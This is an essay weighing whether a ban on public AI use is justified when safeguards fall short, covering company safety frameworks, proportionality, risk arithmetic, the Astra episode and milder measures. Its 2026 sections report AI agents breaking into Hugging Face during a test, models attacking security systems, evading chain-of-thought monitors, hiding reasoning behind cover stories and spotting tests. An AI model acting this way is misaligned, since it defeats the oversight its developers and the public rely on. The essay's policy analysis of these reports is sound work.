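# Is a ban on public AI use justified when no adequate safeguard exists?

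## What the question asks

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can do many kinds of tasks, including writing, answering questions, producing software and carrying out long jobs with little supervision. A few companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, and offer many of them to anyone who opens an account. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that can help a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. Developers therefore add safeguards, and mostly decide for themselves when the safeguards are good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage these risks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

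The question is what a government should do when an AI system's safeguards are not good enough. One answer is that the public should not have the system at all, much as private individuals may not have nuclear weapons. Mcmurchie (2026) gives the popular version of this argument in a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, saying that if nuclear weapons were sold on every corner, we would be in ruins, and punishing people afterwards would not have helped.

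### A ban on what?

Public use means use by people outside the developer, whether through an app, a downloaded copy or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). A ban is a legal prohibition, with or without an end date. Under a ban on public use, the developer can still keep and run the model.

Many people who call for "a ban on AI" want something else. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks (bills and treaty drafts define it in different ways). Browne (2026) is asking for a ban on development: nobody may build the thing, so the question of who may use it never comes up. A bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has a similar target. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, supports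 stopping frontier development and insists that this does not require banning AI, or even banning downloadable models. (The author works for a company that serves such models, and discloses it.)

A legislature can also forbid one kind of use without banning the model. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain forms of social scoring, whichever model is used. Or a government can suspend a single product by ordering its withdrawal until a problem is fixed, as happened to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

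Campaigners often group bans on developing, deploying and using AI together. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal with Nobel laureates among its signatories, seeks prohibitions on the "development, deployment, and use" of unacceptably risky systems. But evidence for one prohibition does not automatically support another. If tests show that a chatbot gives novices real help with pathogens, that is a reason to keep it from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from the developer's own biosecurity staff. If the worry is that a model might escape its developer's control during training, a ban on public use comes too late to help.

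Bans also differ in how they end. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Proposals often specify what must be shown to lift the ban, but not to whom.

### Hosted models and open weights

How much a ban on public use must do depends on how the public gets the model. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. With open weights, the developer publishes these numbers for download. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, and users only exchange messages with it. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that runs from models no outsider can access, through apps and APIs, to APIs that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), and then to full download.

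*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, lists what a developer that hosts its model can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other tools and pass it on without the developer knowing.

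Many safeguards are also just extra software around the model, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. The same paper contrasts closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from one site. OpenAI could not have recalled that release. Platforms can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual wrongdoers but not a determined one who finds the file elsewhere.

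For a hosted model, a ban on public use is an order to one company to switch off a service. For an open-weight model, the order has to come before publication. Once the weights are published, the state would have to forbid possession of a file that people already keep on their own machines, possibly in many countries.

### Use inside the company

Deployment means making a system available for use, and external deployment means making it available to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An internally deployed model is past the experimental stage and is used for real work, such as writing the company's code or running its research.

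Internal systems often carry fewer safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change code or start training another model. Outsiders also see much less of internal systems, which generate none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that public products do. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. New laws in California and New York do mention internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

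A ban on public use therefore stops the deployment that outsiders can watch but lets companies keep using AI internally, where outsiders can't. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and might cut back external deployment for competitive gain. In November 2026 Axios reported, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The companies have already chosen something close to the situation that a ban would create.

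### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for a ban on public use looks like this:

1. The system poses a serious risk.
2. No adequate mitigation exists.
3. When a system poses a serious risk and no adequate mitigation exists, the state should deny the public its use.
4. Society already treats nuclear weapons this way.

So a ban on public use of the system is justified.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 to 3 alone. Premise 4 is a precedent meant to make premise 3 believable. If a critic shows that AI is unlike a nuclear weapon, the argument loses that support but may still have others.

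Objections to premise 1 are mostly about facts: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what it should be compared with. People could already do a good deal of harm with search engines, textbooks and older models, so even a frightening capability may add little risk to that baseline. This added risk is called marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to estimate, and that small increases over successive releases can compound into a large one even if each looked acceptable at the time. Evidence that the newest model adds little risk compared with the last one is therefore not enough to show that the series is safe.

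Premise 2 draws technical disputes about whether particular safeguards work. It is also a stronger claim than it looks, because many safeguards have nothing to do with the model. A safeguard (or mitigation) is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile vaccines. The premise is about the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the mitigations, inside the model and outside it. A demonstration that someone tricked a chatbot into a forbidden answer is relevant to the residual risk but doesn't settle how large it is. An opponent of a ban can't just cite the outside measures either, because Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related threats.

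Premise 3 is a claim about what the state ought to do, and it has respectable precedents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable in themselves and prohibit them instead of managing them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that development and deployment of a system with unacceptable risk should stop until the risk is manageable. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model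 whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

That is weaker than a ban, because the companies volunteered and set their own thresholds for what is intolerable. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that nothing prevents a company from setting the threshold too high or setting none.

People who reject premise 3 tend to say that it ignores what the public would lose, or that it hands a powerful technology to a few companies and the state. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* calls the second complaint a sleight of hand, arguing that the alternative to unrestricted access is careful distribution, and that nobody proposes unlimited access for governments and none for everyone else. This is a fair answer to someone who opposes all safeguards, but a weaker defence of a complete ban on public use, because such a ban leaves the system with its developer and whoever else the law exempts.

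The objection to premise 4 is that the nuclear analogy fails. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) points out that nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can trace, whereas AI is general-purpose software designed for mass use. A chart from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists catastrophic risk among the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. The differences it lists include that the private sector leads AI and that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

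### What "no adequate mitigation" can mean

Two people can both accept premise 2 and mean different things by it, and then they should want different things from the government.

There may be no known adequate mitigation, even if some safeguards exist, because everyone can see that they fall short. Open weights are the clearest example. Developers have tried to make models that resist tampering, but Bengio and colleagues report research in which attackers got past such defences by retraining the model on harmful examples. Ordering a developer to fix the problem is pointless when nobody knows an adequate fix. The options are to withhold the system or to offer it in a form for which safeguards do exist, such as a hosted service. Any ban has to last until research produces an adequate safeguard, and nobody can say when that will be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)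 quotes one company's promise to pause in this situation "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk".

In other cases, a good mitigation is known but the developer has not applied it. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in the safeguards they use. They also cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce some useful abilities. If a developer skips a step like that, the obvious remedy is an order to take it, backed by a fine or suspension of that one product, because a general ban would also punish competitors that had taken the step.

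The hardest case is one where the developer has applied a safeguard but nobody can verify that it works. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards may have reduced the risk enough, but there is too little evidence to tell. The direct response is to gather more evidence by giving independent testers access, releasing in stages, or paying for better tests. A ban in the meantime may keep a safe system from the public.

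Whether that is acceptable depends largely on who carries the burden of proof. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry quoted by Today in the Markets, takes a precautionary view. He compares public deployment of AI to testing nuclear bombs above ground and wants the makers to prove safety first.

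Official texts use both meanings. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the Seoul text, says companies will hold a model back "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Read literally, this allows a company to release a model if its safeguards probably work, even if it cannot prove that they do. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* also quotes a stricter wording from 2023, which says developers should not deploy a model whose severe risks "cannot be mitigated with sufficiently high confidence". Under this wording, the company should not release the model until it has stronger evidence that its safeguards work.

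### The test that courts use

Premise 3 omits what the public would lose, whether lighter measures are available, and whether a ban would work. When a government restricts a right, courts in many countries consider these issues using a standard test called the principle of proportionality, though American courts mostly use other tests. The government must first have a legitimate aim. *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* gives the other requirements as three questions. Is the restriction a useful means to that aim? Is there no less intrusive means? Is the burden on the right proportional to the benefit? Lawyers call these requirements suitability, necessity and balance.

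Protecting people from mass harm is a legitimate aim, so the dispute at that stage is over whether the danger from AI is real and the safeguards are inadequate (premises 1 and 2). A ban's suitability is in doubt if, for example, it covers a hosted model while an equally capable one is free to download.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain that under EU law a measure is necessary if no less restrictive *and equally effective* means exists. To show that a ban is unnecessary, an opponent must therefore name a milder measure that works as well. If the milder measure works somewhat less well, the next step is to weigh the extra safety the ban provides against the extra restriction it imposes.

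In the EU version of the test, a measure fails on balance only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and courts give regulators some discretion where the evidence is complex. A ban could survive in court and still be a poor decision, so someone deciding whether to impose one needs a stricter standard than a judge reviewing it later. The measurements are also poor. Mougan and colleagues applied the test to a far lighter burden, the requirement that developers evaluate their models for risk. Even there, they found no settled method for comparing effectiveness with burden, and the last step required what they call a normative judgment.

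A measure has to pass every part of the test, so the order is partly a matter of convenience. Courts usually consider suitability before necessity. Once safeguards have proved inadequate, however, it makes more sense for a policymaker to look for a measure short of a ban before asking whether a ban would work. If a lighter measure works, the inquiry ends. A ban that passes the test this year may fail it next year because someone has found a safeguard or a rival developer has published equivalent weights.

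## Judging whether safeguards are inadequate

Many companies that build frontier models have published the procedure they use to judge their own safeguards, usually called a frontier safety framework or policy. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, these documents combine tests for dangerous capabilities with conditions under which the company will halt development or deployment. A regulator would have to follow much the same steps, so the procedure is worth studying even for someone who doesn't trust the companies that wrote it.

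### From a named harm to a tolerance

Safeguards can only be judged adequate or inadequate against a particular harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Most complaints about chatbots involve less severe harms, which OpenAI handles under other rules. If a government also cares about those harms, a company's finding that its model passed an assessment for severe harms is of limited use.

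The next step is to decide how capable a model must be before the harm becomes a realistic prospect. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without a human. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly distinguishes between helping people with basic training make known weapons and replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a new one.

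Then the developer tests the model. An attacker may find a way past the model's refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level.

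A model that stays below every threshold needs no special safeguards under these frameworks. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that scan conversations for misuse, watch for suspicious accounts, or limit some functions to vetted users. The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists each route to the harm, the safeguards on that route, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. Google DeepMind requires a similar assessment. For its most dangerous capability levels, it also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

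The final step is to compare the residual risk with a tolerable level of risk, and the frameworks are vaguest here. A usable tolerance would give a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. OpenAI instead asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind asks whether the risk is at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic asks whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a developer had met any of these standards. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

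### What the companies promise when safeguards fall short

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until its safeguards are sufficient. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The halt could be short, because specifying a safeguard is easier than building one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when this version of the framework came out, argues more broadly that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards mostly leave out how confident the company must be that the safeguards work.

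Google DeepMind promises that if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability for misuse, the company will consider it fit for release only once mitigations have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This condition applies to external deployment, not to internal use or further development, although separate requirements cover the security of the model's weights. When judging whether the risk is acceptable, the company may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models.

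Anthropic is the most open about making its commitments depend on its rivals. Its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its protections against biological and chemical misuse, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. Both promises cover only models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Outside these cases, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

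This is weaker than Anthropic's earlier promise. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which said that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described the change as replacing hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments", but credited the company for admitting it openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later.

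OpenAI had loosened its own promise a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk", and would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself is narrower, allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards after a rival's release only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. But the clause makes OpenAI's standard depend on another company's conduct, which the old wording did not.

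Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious reason for weakening its voluntary promise, but it applies only to a company acting alone. A law that stopped every developer at the same point would avoid the problem, at least within the country that passed it, and Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Its reasoning therefore also supports binding rules, though not necessarily a ban on public use.

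In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at the organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so even the highest-scoring company could have improved by adopting practices from the others' frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

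The researchers also assessed whether each company commits to pausing development if it cannot achieve the controls its own thresholds call for. Most companies gave themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores measure the companies' written frameworks, which may be better or worse than their practice, and they predate the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks. The researchers add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, someone deciding on a ban should not treat a company's framework as a guarantee that it will stop.

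### Twelve successes a week

The frameworks give no number for tolerable risk, but a calculation with hypothetical figures can show what setting one would involve. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million of them attempts serious misuse in a given week, for a total of 1,200 attempts. If the safeguards stop 99% of these attempts, 12 succeed each week, or 624 a year.

Whether this is adequate depends mostly on what a successful attack leads to. If each one lets a criminal write a more convincing scam, society already tolerates far worse harms. If each one instead has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of OpenAI's definition, the service causes such a catastrophe about every 1,600 years. At one in 10,000, it causes one about every 16 years, and at one in 100, about six a year. The safeguards are equally good in all three cases, so knowing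 that a safeguard stops 99% of attacks is not enough to decide whether the public should have the model.

The 99% figure is also fragile because it assumes that each would-be attacker tries only once. If each tries ten times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, nearly 10% of them succeed and the weekly figure rises from 12 to about 115. If one attacker finds a reliable method and posts it online, the figure could be higher still until the developer blocks it. But a developer can keep the number down by detecting repeated attempts and closing the account, so monitoring matters as well as refusals.

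The twelve weekly successes also have to be compared with what would have happened without the chatbot. If, in ten of those cases, the person would have obtained the same help from a free downloadable model, the chatbot's marginal risk comes from the other two, and withdrawing it would prevent only two successes a week. This is the right figure for a government considering whether to suspend one product.

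Measuring a product's risk against its competitors can be badly misleading when the decision covers a whole class of products. If two equally capable chatbots have equally poor safeguards, each company can truthfully claim that its own product adds almost no risk, since misusers would switch to the other one. Yet together the two products account for all of the risk. The SaferAI researchers warn that this kind of comparison could let standards slip collectively. A government that can restrict both products should compare the risk when both are available with the risk when neither is.

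The frameworks use inconsistent baselines. OpenAI measures a model's biological capability against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as the industry advances. But when OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide how much protection is enough, they may consider what rivals currently offer, which changes over time. Anthropic tries to handle the problem by reporting both absolute and marginal risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. When a marginal-risk argument is a major part of a decision to proceed, the company's board and its oversight trust must approve the risk report.

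### What happened in 2026

The procedure had its hardest public test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

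A second reason for alarm came during a cybersecurity test, when other OpenAI models working as agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quoted the company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

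On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were nonetheless sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The most advanced cyber functions went only to a small group of testers at first. (Anthropic had been more restrictive in April, when it gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.)

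OpenAI had evidence for its conclusion. In the company's tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The company also tested whether a model given a very hard task would cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards switched off, the older model tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

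The refusal figure means that the model let through 8.5% of the test requests, or about one in twelve. This is not an estimate of how often misuse works in practice, because the model's refusals are only one layer of protection and the test consists of attacks designed to succeed. To reach the 99% of the illustrative example, the other layers would have to stop about 88% of what the model let through. OpenAI's announcement has no combined figure for all the layers, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

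One safeguard had weakened in the meantime. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch bad intentions early. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI responds that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than the older model overall. This is reassuring about Astra's ordinary behaviour but less reassuring about the monitors, which are meant to catch the cases where it misbehaves.

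The episode can support either side of the argument about a ban. On 7 August the developer itself could not show that its safeguards were adequate, so there would have been strong grounds for a suspension that day. By the developer's account, those grounds were gone within a month, so a ban without an early review would have lasted longer than was justified. A sceptic would reply that the developer declared the problem solved when it wanted to sell Astra.

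Reports from later in the autumn are gloomier. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the Axios story behind the staff doubts described earlier, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said the strongest internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" for it. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

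OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that it had already delayed one model's early training to improve security. The two dozen sources are anonymous and aren't a representative sample of two large companies. Their testimony is good evidence that the next generation of models may arrive before its safeguards do. Because it concerns models that the public doesn't have, it is weak evidence that the products now on sale are unacceptably dangerous.

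If models can recognise tests and disguise their reasoning, developers can turn to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity means. After finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, OpenAI stressed the need for ways of checking a model that go beyond reading its chain of thought. The monitoring it introduced in August already uses detectors that inspect internal activity at every step of the model's output. These pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. A developer can cite such detectors as one more layer of protection, but flagging suspicious activity does not show that the model is safe.

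### Who has to prove it

When evidence is this incomplete, the decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI took on that burden itself when it acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. A government that had to prove Astra dangerous before acting would probably still have been gathering evidence when the model was released.

Safety cases are the usual way to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as tied to a particular setting, so a case for giving a model to vetted testers would not cover the general public. According to the SaferAI study, a safety case for frontier AI usually rests on one of three arguments: that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. The first is the easiest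 to make, but it stops holding as models improve. OpenAI could no longer use it for Astra's cyber abilities and had to rely on its safeguards and the model's good behaviour, which are both harder to demonstrate to an outsider.

*Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. The companies have been moving in the same direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings previously unseen behaviour.

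A good practical reason to put the initial burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the test results and the usage records, while a regulator has only what the developer hands over or the law compels it to disclose. The opposing argument is that nobody can prove that a system that answers any question will never give a harmful answer, so a developer with the whole burden might never meet it. A sensible rule would divide the burden. The developer would have to produce the evidence and a reasoned case that the residual risk is within the tolerance, and the system would stay off the market until it did. The regulator would then have to identify a specific gap, such as an untested route to the harm or a safeguard that independent testers have bypassed, before it could call the safeguards inadequate.

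### Developers as judges of their own safeguards

Under all three frameworks, the developer decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the oversight trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, found that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit.

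This is partly defensible. Few outsiders have the access or the staff to run the tests, and the companies have sometimes acted against their own commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it stopped training runs in August. They also face some legal pressure, since California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and the threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less.

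The conflict of interest affects some of a developer's statements much more than others. A company has little to gain from announcing that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability or that its monitoring has become less reliable, so a regulator can act on such admissions without waiting for confirmation. But a claim that the safeguards are now sufficient lets the company sell the product, so someone who doesn't profit from the answer needs to check it. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, which is the right kind of check, provided that the testers are free to publish an unfavourable result. Outside judges also bring disputes, as the one over Claude Fable 5's safeguards showed.

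### A standard that nothing passes

People who oppose a ban often suspect that its supporters first decide safeguards are "inadequate" and then choose a standard to match. No safeguard is perfect, so anyone who wants a product banned can always ask for a slightly better one.

Requiring proof that serious misuse of the illustrative chatbot succeeds less than once a year would amount to banning it. Its users make 62,400 attempts at serious misuse each year, so the safeguards would have to stop more than 99.998% of them. By a standard statistical rule, testers would need about 187,000 independent attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that the safeguards were that reliable. Even then, the result would cover only the methods of attack the testers had thought of.

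For some harms that would be correct. If each success really had a one-in-100 chance of killing thousands of people, a developer that could not meet the standard should not be serving a billion users. For lesser harms the same standard would be far too strict. To guard against abuse of the standard, the regulator should set the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate before the test results come in, and say what evidence would show that a developer is within those limits. If it cannot describe any feasible result that would pass, it should argue openly for a permanent prohibition instead of blaming the safeguards.

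The standard for adequacy can also be too low. Google DeepMind writes that mitigations should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic's risk reports likewise explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A company can reasonably weigh benefits before it releases a product, but a government considering a ban weighs them later, when it asks what the public would lose. If it has already used them to relax the definition of "adequate", it counts them twice. The regulator should therefore judge adequacy on the harm alone, and accept that a system may fail this test and still be worth keeping.

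## Measures short of a full ban

Even if a system's safeguards are inadequate, a ban passes the necessity test only if no milder measure would work as well. Which measures work depends on the harm. If strangers might use a model to break into computer networks, checking users' identities may be enough. Identity checks do nothing for a lonely teenager who has grown dependent on a chatbot, but an age limit or a limit on hours might help.

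Governments and developers have both used measures lighter than a ban. These range from a slower launch, which has little downside for the public, to an order that takes a product off the market.

### Slower releases and vetted users

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first, watches how people use it and then widens access. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. It did something similar in September 2026 with Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

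Staging is good at catching faults that any user might run into, but poor at catching rare misuse. Suppose again that one user in a million attempts serious misuse in a given week. A group of 10,000 testers would produce one attempt every hundred weeks on average, so a ten-week trial would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. If people can download the model, as they could with GPT-2, the developer can't return to an earlier stage when the trial goes badly.

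A developer can also limit a model to users it has vetted. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to secure important software, and did not release it to the public. Anthropic (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the programme a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

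Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The programme now has three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. If a law had banned all public use of Mythos Preview in April, these organisations would have lost access too, and attackers might have found some of the flaws first. This is a good argument for vetted access over a full ban, although the flaws still have to be fixed after they are found.

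Vetted access leaves some organisations out. Anthropic picked the partners, and a small hospital is less likely to be among them than Apple is. Adding partners makes vetted access more useful but less protective, because each one is another place where a thief or a dishonest employee could get at the model. If every organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

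### Routing risky requests

Another option is to sell everyone the same product but send risky requests to a weaker model. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale since September 2026, declines high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to Anthropic's Opus models. Vetted defenders and researchers can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with those safeguards relaxed.

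Routing flagged requests to a less capable model makes false alarms less disruptive. A biology student whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer, so the developer can use a more sensitive filter than if every alarm led to a refusal. But the filter still has to detect dangerous requests, and an attacker may disguise the purpose of a request or split a project into questions that each look innocent. The fallback model must also be safe enough to answer, which becomes harder to ensure as fallback models improve. Anthropic, for example, now counts Opus 5.5 among its most capable models.

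### Age limits

Some harms fall mainly on children, and American states have passed laws to limit them. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted twelve states that had enacted rules in 2026 for companion chatbots, which are designed to build an emotional relationship with the user. All twelve require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. California went further in September with Adam's Law, which sets time limits for young users of AI platforms (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). A New York law from October requires companies to block harmful features for users under 18, such as a chatbot pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

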